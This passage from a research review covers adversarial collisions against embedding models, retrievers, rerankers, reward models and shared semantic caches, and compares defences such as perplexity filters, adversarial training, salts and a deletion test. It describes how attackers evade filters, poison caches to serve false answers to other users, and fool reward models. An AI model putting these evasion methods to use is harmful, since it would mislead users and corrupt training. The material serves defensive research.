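Overlooked differences don't fully explain collisions. Aggressive collisions scored higher on average than true paraphrases, so something in them must have raised the score. Jacobsen and colleagues note that the same input can illustrate both excessive invariance and excessive sensitivity, depending on the comparison. A collision shows excessive invariance when compared with a real paraphrase, because the detector accepts both despite their different meanings. The same collision shows excessive sensitivity if the detector rejects a slightly different string of gibberish that is equally meaningless.

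### Tolerance to rewording

Zhang and colleagues argue that semantic caches are inherently open to false matches by comparing them with hashes. A hash is a short key of fixed length that a program computes from data of any length. There are more possible inputs than keys, so some inputs must share a key. Security software therefore uses hashes with an "avalanche effect", in which a tiny change to the input changes the key unpredictably. Under one strict standard, changing a single bit of the input should change each bit of the key with a probability of 50%.

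A semantic cache needs a property called locality. If a user rewords a question, the new embedding has to stay close to the old one, or the cache won't find the stored answer. The embedding therefore works as a "fuzzy hash". Its tolerance for rewording rules out the avalanche effect, in which a small change to the input produces a very different hash.

They try to make this trade-off precise with a lower bound on wrong matches. Let $h$ be the probability that a query matches a particular stored answer, and let $P(\text{right})$ be the probability that this answer would be right for a query, whether or not the cache matches them. Every match is either right or wrong, so

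$$P(\text{wrong and match})=h-P(\text{right and match})\ \ge\ h-P(\text{right})$$

The inequality holds because queries that are right and match are a subset of all those for which the answer is right. Dividing by $h$ gives

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{match})\ \ge\ 1-\frac{P(\text{right})}{h}$$

Suppose the stored answer is right for 30% of queries and the cache returns it for 40%. Out of 1,000 queries, the cache returns the answer 400 times, but at most 300 of those can be right. At least 100 of the 400, or 25%, are therefore wrong, and the formula gives the same result, $1-0.3/0.4=0.25$.

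The bound is correct but of little use for understanding collisions. When $P(\text{right})$ exceeds $h$, it is negative and so gives no information. For example, a cache that returns the answer for only 20% of queries in the same case gets a bound of −0.5. The derivation amounts to the observation that a cache that returns an answer too often must sometimes be wrong. It doesn't use embeddings or locality, so it would hold equally for a cache in which a person decided every match.

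More importantly, it relies on an average over ordinary queries, which can't predict the result of an attacker's deliberate search for exceptions. In the cache experiments, no test question matched the planted entry without an attack, so the measured $h$ was 0, a value for which the bound isn't defined. After the full attack, more than 80% of the questions matched.

The argument about locality is more useful without the bound, although it doesn't prove that collisions are unavoidable. Locality requires similar embeddings only for paraphrases, not for unrelated texts, and a system that judged meaning perfectly would tolerate rewording and still reject every collision. But locality does make collisions easier to find. Hashes with an avalanche effect also have collisions, but every change scrambles the key, so someone searching for a collision can't tell whether he is getting closer.

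With an embedding model, small changes to a text usually produce small changes in its score, so an attacker can keep the changes that raise it. The search by Gupta and colleagues does this one symbol at a time. For intent routing with BGE-base, the strings' average similarity to the query was 0.771 after 2,000 attempted changes, 0.823 after 10,000 and 0.852 after 50,000. The share of strings that returned the same top result as the query also rose, from 68.3% to 83.9% to 89.1%.

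### What a high cosine guarantees

The limit that Gupta and colleagues give on how far a document's score can change follows in two steps. Let $Q$ and $Q^*$ be the embeddings of the query and the string, both of length 1, with cosine similarity $c$. The squared distance between them is

$$\lVert Q-Q^*\rVert^2=Q\cdot Q-2\,Q\cdot Q^*+Q^*\cdot Q^*=2-2c$$

A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). For any document whose embedding $A$ also has length 1,

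$$|Q\cdot A-Q^*\cdot A|=|(Q-Q^*)\cdot A|\le\lVert Q-Q^*\rVert\,\lVert A\rVert=\sqrt{2-2c}$$

At $c=0.9$, the limit is $\sqrt{0.2}\approx0.45$, so the bound guarantees that the best document stays first only if it leads by more than 0.89. In the milk and mucus example, the best document led by only 0.135 but still came first.

The bound is loose because it covers the worst case, in which a document's embedding points exactly along the difference between $Q$ and $Q^*$. Actual changes were much smaller. In the intent-routing test with BGE-base, the score of the query's top result fell in 79.7% of cases. Among those cases, the median fall was 0.040, compared with a limit of about 0.54 at the average similarity, and the result still came first in 89.0%.

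Rival documents also tend to rise or fall together. If two documents have embeddings $A_1$ and $A_2$ with cosine similarity $d$, the same inequality limits the change in the gap between their scores to

$$|(Q-Q^*)\cdot(A_1-A_2)|\le\sqrt{2-2c}\,\sqrt{2-2d}$$

With $c=0.9$ and $d=0.8$, this is 0.28 instead of 0.89. The highest-ranked documents are often about the same subject, so high values of $d$ should be common. But 0.28 is still twice the lead in the milk example, so a guarantee of this kind can't explain most of the preserved results. Those results depend on where the documents lie, which the cosine between the query and the string doesn't determine.

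The bound also starts from a string that already has a high cosine similarity with the query, so it doesn't explain how a meaningless string can get one. It applies only to models that compare separate embeddings, whereas the paraphrase detectors that Song and colleagues fooled were cross-encoders.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, analyse the opposite attack, in which a paraphrase keeps the meaning of a text but moves its embedding far enough to change a classifier's answer. They use a second embedding model to measure the change in meaning. For a small edit $u$, $u^\top Au$ is the squared movement in the attacked model's embedding and $u^\top Bu$ the squared movement in the second model's. The text's vulnerability is the largest possible ratio of the two:

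$$\lambda^*=\max_{u\neq0}\frac{u^\top A u}{u^\top B u}$$

If $\lambda^*$ is 9, some small edit moves the attacked model's embedding three times as far as the second model's. A collision needs a large change in meaning that barely moves the attacked model's embedding, so the smallest ratio would be more relevant than the largest. But even the smallest ratio would describe only small edits to the input, and a collision is a completely different text.

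## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A filter for gibberish stops the crudest collisions with almost no drawback, but an attacker who expects it can write text that passes. Adversarial training, which trains a model on manipulated examples so that it learns to resist them, makes most attacks harder without making the model worse at its job, but an attacker who searches persistently can usually still fool it. Shared caches have the most complete protection, because a service can stop sharing them, but it then loses much of the saving from caching.

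### Filtering out improbable text

Song and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of their collisions and of genuine text from the same datasets. They set the filter's perplexity threshold low enough to catch 90% of each kind of collision. The table gives the percentage of genuine text that the filter would also discard.

| Collisions to catch | MRPC | QQP | News search | Persona-Chat | CNN/DailyMail |
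|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip baseline | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Aggressive | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| Regularised | 47.5 | 15.8 | 29.3 | 76.5 | 52.8 |
| Natural | 94.9 | 20.5 | 13.7 | 93.8 | 59.8 |

On MRPC, a GPT-2 perplexity threshold that removed 90% of the natural collisions also removed 94.9% of the genuine sentences. Discarding 90% of all text at random would have been a slightly better defence. The filter performed this badly because the collisions generally had lower perplexity than the genuine sentences. The attack chooses words that are probable under a language model, whereas journalists have to write about particular people and share prices. Settling for removing 80% of the natural collisions hardly helps, since the filter would still discard 89.2% of the genuine text on MRPC and 86.5% on Persona-Chat.

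The filter did much better against natural collisions on QQP, probably because the attack there gave no weight to fluency when choosing among the words GPT-2 proposed.

An attacker can get past a filter that catches 90% of collisions by running GPT-2 himself and submitting only the texts that pass. Each collision takes a minute or less to generate, so he could still produce more than a hundred usable ones a day.

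Attacks on search engines get past perplexity filters in similar ways. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* tests a filter that discards only passages with a higher perplexity than any genuine passage, so it removes no genuine text. The filter caught the standard attack, which adds 100 optimised tokens to the attacker's message. The researchers tried three versions designed to evade it. One added GPT-2's perplexity to the search objective, one considered only words in GPT-2's top 1%, and one cut the optimised text to ten tokens. All three kept most of their success. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* also reports that perplexity hardly detects its adversarial documents, even though they make no sense.

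A filter based on embedding length worked better. Attacks on dot-product models tend to produce unusually long embeddings, because length raises the score. The filter discards any passage whose embedding is longer than the longest genuine one. Without the filter, one crafted passage reached the top ten for every query about a chosen subject on the Contriever models. With it, ten passages from a version of the attack that penalised length reached the top ten for only 9.6% of queries. The filter doesn't help models that use cosine similarity, which ignores length.

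Among models that use cosine similarity, the choice of model may matter. E5 gives even random pairs of texts a high similarity, and it was consistently easier to attack than MiniLM, which doesn't. The paper suggests training models to spread their embeddings more evenly, but it doesn't test whether this would make them harder to attack.

### Training on manipulated text

Song and colleagues proposed training on collisions but didn't try it, because searching for a new collision for every training example would take too long. Tamber and colleagues avoid most of this time by making a single small change to each text during training. They then test the trained model with a much longer search.

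They trained three kinds of model: a bi-encoder for retrieval, built on a version of E5 the size of BERT; a cross-encoder for reranking, built on Qwen3-0.6B; and a reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B. For a text $x$ and a manipulated copy $x'$, they add a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$w\cdot\max\big(0,\;S(q,x')-S(q,x)\big)^2$$

Here $q$ is the query or prompt and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty, which is called a squared hinge penalty. If the clean text scores 0.40 and the copy scores 0.46, the penalty is $0.0036w$. If the copy scores 0.35, the penalty is zero, so the model can still score damaged text lower than clean text. When the manipulation inserts the query into an irrelevant passage, the penalty applies only if that passage outscores a relevant one.

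The training manipulations were character and word edits, HotFlip swaps, and insertions of sentences or queries. Another method, projected gradient descent (PGD), shifts the token embeddings slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error, without producing readable text. The model then trains on both the shifted and clean versions. A combined model used all of these methods.

Tamber and colleagues ran five attacks. Three edit an irrelevant passage, or a reply that people had rejected, for up to 512 rounds, trying up to 256 versions in each round. The first changes letters or moves, repeats and deletes words. The second uses HotFlip's gradients to propose edits. The third uses a masked language model, which guesses hidden words and so produces more readable text. An attack succeeds if the edited passage ranks first, or if the rejected reply outscores the preferred one. The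 retriever ranks each passage against 8.8 million others, and the reranker ranks it against 100.

The other two attacks insert text. One adds an unrelated sentence to a good passage or reply and counts as successful if the score rises at all. The other adds the query to an irrelevant passage and counts as successful if that passage then ranks first.

The table shows success rates in per cent without adversarial training and with the combined method at medium strength. The average number of rounds is in brackets, counting each failed attack as 512 rounds.

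| Attack | Retriever | After training | Reranker | After training | Reward model | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character and word edits | 99.7 (63) | 93.5 (163) | 94.2 (122) | 80.8 (273) | 93.3 (98) | 62.7 (276) |
| HotFlip swaps | 100 (16) | 100 (24) | 97.9 (62) | 94.5 (151) | 95.3 (94) | 64.7 (272) |
| Masked-model swaps | 100 (34) | 100 (44) | 93.8 (88) | 92.4 (116) | 99.3 (49) | 97.0 (83) |
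| Inserted sentence | 31.2 | 10.4 | 21.1 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.03 |
| Inserted query | 4.3 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 0.03 | – | – |

Training nearly eliminated the insertion attacks on the reranker and the reward model. It helped much less against the edits, especially for the retriever. HotFlip still fooled the retriever every time, though it needed a few more rounds. All these attacks ran directly on the retrained models, and HotFlip used their gradients, so the attacker had full knowledge of the defence.

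A defence can look much stronger than it is if the attacker's search is short. Tamber and colleagues repeated the character and word edits on a retriever that they had trained strongly against this same attack. When the search covered at most about 8,000 versions, the attack succeeded 9.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the model without this training. With the full search of about 131,000 versions, the rates rose to 78.0% with the training and 99.7% without it.

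However, some of the successful attacks are weaker evidence of a flaw than they seem, because the attacks could use words from the query or related to it. In one example, the query is whether caffeine is a narcotic, and the starting passage is about trees. After 128 masked-model swaps, the passage is about "planting coffee into the brain" and coffee poisoning, which is still a terrible answer but is now related to the query. This may partly explain why training hardly reduced the success of masked-model swaps.

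The combined training did little harm to ordinary performance. The retriever's average score rose from 57.0 to 57.7 and the reranker's from 61.5 to 62.4, on a scale of 0 to 100 for how well a model orders its first ten results. The reward model's accuracy fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%. Training on PAWS, by contrast, made several models worse at other comparisons. The combined training may have avoided this because the hinge penalty applies only when manipulation raises a text's score, while the ordinary loss still determines how clean texts compare with each other.

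The main drawback is therefore the computing needed for training. The combined method took 20 hours to train the retriever on one H100 (a data-centre processor). On four H100s, it took 40 hours to train the reranker and 9 hours to train the reward model. Once trained, the model needs no more computing resources to run than before.

Using a larger model is not a substitute for adversarial training. Tamber and colleagues also attacked three sizes of a Skywork reward model that, as far as they knew, had not been adversarially trained. Character and word edits succeeded against 86.0% of replies for the model with 1 billion weights, 57.3% for 3 billion and 84.0% for 8 billion.

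### Does protection carry over to other attacks?

A defender can't train against every possible attack, so it matters whether training against one helps with the rest. Tamber and colleagues trained each model with each method at several strengths, then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how consistently robustness rises with training strength.

For the retriever, stronger training on character and word edits correlated with attacks needing more rounds, at 0.97 for the same attack, 0.87 for HotFlip and 0.68 for masked-model swaps. These correlations measure how consistent the increase was and give little indication of its size. At the strongest setting, HotFlip needed an average of 24 rounds instead of 16 and still succeeded every time.

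Protection against edits didn't reliably extend to insertions. After training on medium-strength character and word edits, the reranker was slightly more likely to raise a passage's score when it contained an unrelated sentence (23.0%, up from 21.1%). Training on insertions reduced that rate to 0.2%, but HotFlip then needed 52 rounds against the reranker instead of 62. For the reward model, by contrast, training on insertions also raised the number of rounds needed for character and word edits, from 98 to 163.

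Tamber and colleagues also trained the models to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores. This helped little, and HotFlip then needed fewer rounds to attack the reranker, as one would expect if collisions exploit a model's tolerance. The team left paraphrases out of the combined method.

Their most realistic test used the reward models to train chatbots, which in effect act as attackers that adapt to the defence. Versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained with the more robust reward models drifted less from the original chatbot. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as judge, preferred their replies in about 46% of comparisons and preferred the replies of chatbots trained with the ordinary reward model in 39% to 43%. The gain is statistically significant but small.

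None of these experiments used a paraphrase detector, and all the attacks started from real text, so the results don't show whether such training would stop collisions written from scratch, as in Song and colleagues' attack. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks* provides the nearest evidence. In its preliminary results, training on documents generated by its attack made the attack less successful without harming retrieval.

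### Protecting a shared cache

Some services can't retrain their embedding model, but they can change other parts of the cache. Zhang and colleagues, who had made caches return planted answers to other users, tested a secret "salt" as a defence. The service picks five random tokens and adds them to every prompt before embedding it, both when it stores an answer and when it looks one up. A reworded question should still match the original, but the attacker no longer knows exactly what text the model embeds.

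The salt lowered the attack's hit rate by 9.5 to 21.0 percentage points, depending on its position in the prompt. In a second type of cache, which reuses a model's intermediate calculations instead of its finished answers, the reduction was 8.3 to 10.8 points. Hit rates without the salt were above 80%, so most questions still returned the planted answer. This isn't very surprising, since many of the crafted prompts had also worked on different embedding models. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many genuine matches the salt prevented.

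Giving each user a separate cache works much better. A question can then match only prompts from the same user, so an attacker's entry never reaches anyone else. But if a thousand people ask the same question, the service must run the language model a thousand times and store a thousand near-identical answers. Zhang and colleagues give no figures for the extra computation and storage, which would depend on how often different users ask the same things. The increase would be far larger for a help desk than for a service whose users mostly ask about their own documents.

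For services that want to keep sharing, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, compared a range of defences on about 2,400 poisoned cache entries. They adjusted each defence so that it wrongly rejected about 5% of genuine matches. The entries were of three kinds:

- Optimised collisions, which combine an injected instruction with a suffix found by gradient search, as in the earlier attack.
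- Appended answers, which take a real question and add a false answer or an instruction to print one.
- Reworded questions, which work the false answer into a question of normal length, such as "What date did Samuel Blackwell die, 1945?"

The table gives the percentage of entries that each defence blocked and the time it added to each match, in milliseconds.

| Defence | Optimised collisions | Appended answers | Reworded questions | Added time |
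|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher similarity threshold | 95.5 | 37.2 | 24.0 | – |
| Perplexity | 42.5 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 78.7 |
| Secret salt | 100.0 | 61.4 | 37.5 | – |
| Agreement of three embedding models | 98.6 | 36.1 | 31.3 | 20.8 |
| Classifier for harmful text | 100.0 | 45.4 | 30.0 | 57.1 |
| Language model as judge | 100.0 | 69.5 | 72.3 | 4,440 |
| Deletion test | 98.2 | 95.6 | 82.0 | 0.02 |

Only the first kind of entry is a semantic collision, and almost every defence blocked it. The salt's perfect score differs from its result in the earlier test, probably mostly because of the threshold. The earlier caches accepted a match at a similarity of 0.8, whereas these started at 0.9 and each defence then added its own stricter limit. A higher threshold alone blocked 95.5% of the collisions, but it also makes the cache reject more genuine rewordings.

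An attacker could use the other two kinds of prompt instead. They express the victim's question, so every embedding model rates them as similar, and they are fluent enough to pass a perplexity filter.

The deletion test, which is Zhang, Yao and colleagues' own method, looks for the added part. It deletes pieces of the stored prompt $k$ and checks whether any shortened version $s$ is closer to the new question $q$ than the full prompt is:

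$$\text{gain}=\max_{s}\cos\big(E(s),E(q)\big)-\cos\big(E(k),E(q)\big)$$

where $E$ is the embedding model. Deleting part of an honest rewording usually makes it less similar to the question. In the Blackwell example, deleting "1945?" raises the similarity from 0.974 to 0.996, a gain of 0.022, which is well above the threshold of 0.003.

Deleting a harmless phrase such as "Please tell me" also produces a gain, so the cache runs a second check. It rejects the match only if the deleted words appear in the stored answer and not in the new question, or if removing them makes the prompt clearly less similar to the answer. The stored answer about Blackwell contains "1945", so the cache rejects that match. Without the second check, the test wrongly rejected 48% to 94% of genuine matches whose prompts contained harmless instructions, compared with 6% to 13% with it.

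The cache embeds the shortened prompts when it stores an answer, so the test takes little time later. The test needs 11 to 104 kilobytes of extra storage per entry. On three collections of mostly real user requests, it wrongly rejected 5.0% to 5.9% of genuine matches.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues also tested the defence against attackers who knew how it worked. One knew the rule and both thresholds and received the gain for each attempt. The defence cut the share of targets for which this attacker planted a false answer from 26.2% to 2.5%. Another attacker, who knew the victim's exact question and used gradients to keep the gain low, succeeded 8.7% of the time with the defence and 58.7% without it. Attackers could hide the added words by blending them into the question, but the language model was then less likely to give the false answer.

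These are good results, but the first attacker had only 12 attempts per target, in two batches. The share of attempts that got past the defence rose from 16.2% in the first batch to 22.4% in the second, after the attacker had seen some scores. Tamber and colleagues' experience with short searches is a reason to be cautious about how well the defence would hold up against thousands of attempts.

The test also assumes that the stored prompt contains a version of the victim's question plus something extra. The strings of symbols that Gupta and colleagues substituted for real queries contain no such question. If every part of a string contributes to its similarity, deleting a part would not increase that similarity, and the test would accept the match.

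### Detectors and second opinions

Song and colleagues suggested another defence, a classifier trained to distinguish human writing from machine-generated text. They thought it might catch collisions if the attacker didn't know about it. An attacker with access to the classifier could add its score to the search objective, as the researchers had done with a language model's probabilities. The researchers left testing against both kinds of attacker to others.

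The closest evidence comes from the cache comparison. The classifier for harmful text caught every optimised collision because these contained suspicious instructions, but it missed 70% of the reworded questions. It had not learned to treat content such as a false date of death as harmful.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the first two kinds of attack and tested them on the third, counting only reworded questions that had succeeded in planting a false answer. A classifier that used the embeddings of the stored prompt and the new question blocked 61.5% of these, and adding the embedding of the stored answer raised this to 76.3%. One that used only the measurements from the deletion test blocked 96.7%, so a trained detector can recognise a new type of attack if it uses the right features. The deletion test alone, which needs no examples of attacks, blocked 97.9%.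 None of the trained detectors was tested against an attacker who knew about them.

A prompted language model is a more flexible detector. The judge in the table, DeepSeek-v4-flash, voted ten times on whether the cache could reuse an entry. It was the best of the existing methods on reworded questions, but it took 4.4 seconds per match, which defeats the purpose of a cache. Showing it the stored answer made it worse. With the stored answer, it rejected 30.1% of one dataset's genuine entries in all ten votes, so no threshold could keep its false rejections near 5%.

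Another option is to accept a match only if two or more detectors agree. None of the collisions that Song and colleagues crafted on BERT fooled RoBERTa, so requiring both to accept a match would have stopped all of them. This would also reject more real paraphrases. If each detector independently missed 10% of them, the rule would reject 19%, although in practice the two would often miss the same ones.

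Requiring the three embedding models in the cache comparison to agree added much less. It blocked 98.6% of optimised collisions, compared with 95.5% for one model with a higher threshold, and made no difference on appended answers. All three models split text with BERT's vocabulary, and attacks transfer between them fairly often, so they are probably too similar to serve as independent checks. A small cross-encoder trained to predict whether one sentence implies another did better on the fluent attacks, blocking 67.5% of appended answers and 68.5% of reworded questions. It blocked only 87.8% of optimised collisions, fewer than the higher threshold alone.

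Nobody in these studies attacked such a group of models together, although an informed attacker would. He could search for a text that raises the lowest of the models' scores. Gradients are harder to combine when models have different vocabularies, but Gupta and colleagues' symbol search uses no gradients. Fooling two dissimilar models at once should be harder than fooling one, but how much harder is unknown. Similarly, an attacker who knew that a cache used a salt could optimise his prompt to work with many random salts, but neither cache study tried this.

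Untested defences deserve some scepticism, given how the tested ones have fared. *ProGRank* (2026), which proposes a new defence for search systems, cites benchmarks in which many existing defences became weaker when attacks were adapted to them. A mathematical guarantee would prove that a defence works against the attacks it covers. But according to *TriShieldRAG* (2026), such guarantees for ranking models exist only against attackers limited to certain word substitutions, and an attacker who writes a collision can replace the whole text.
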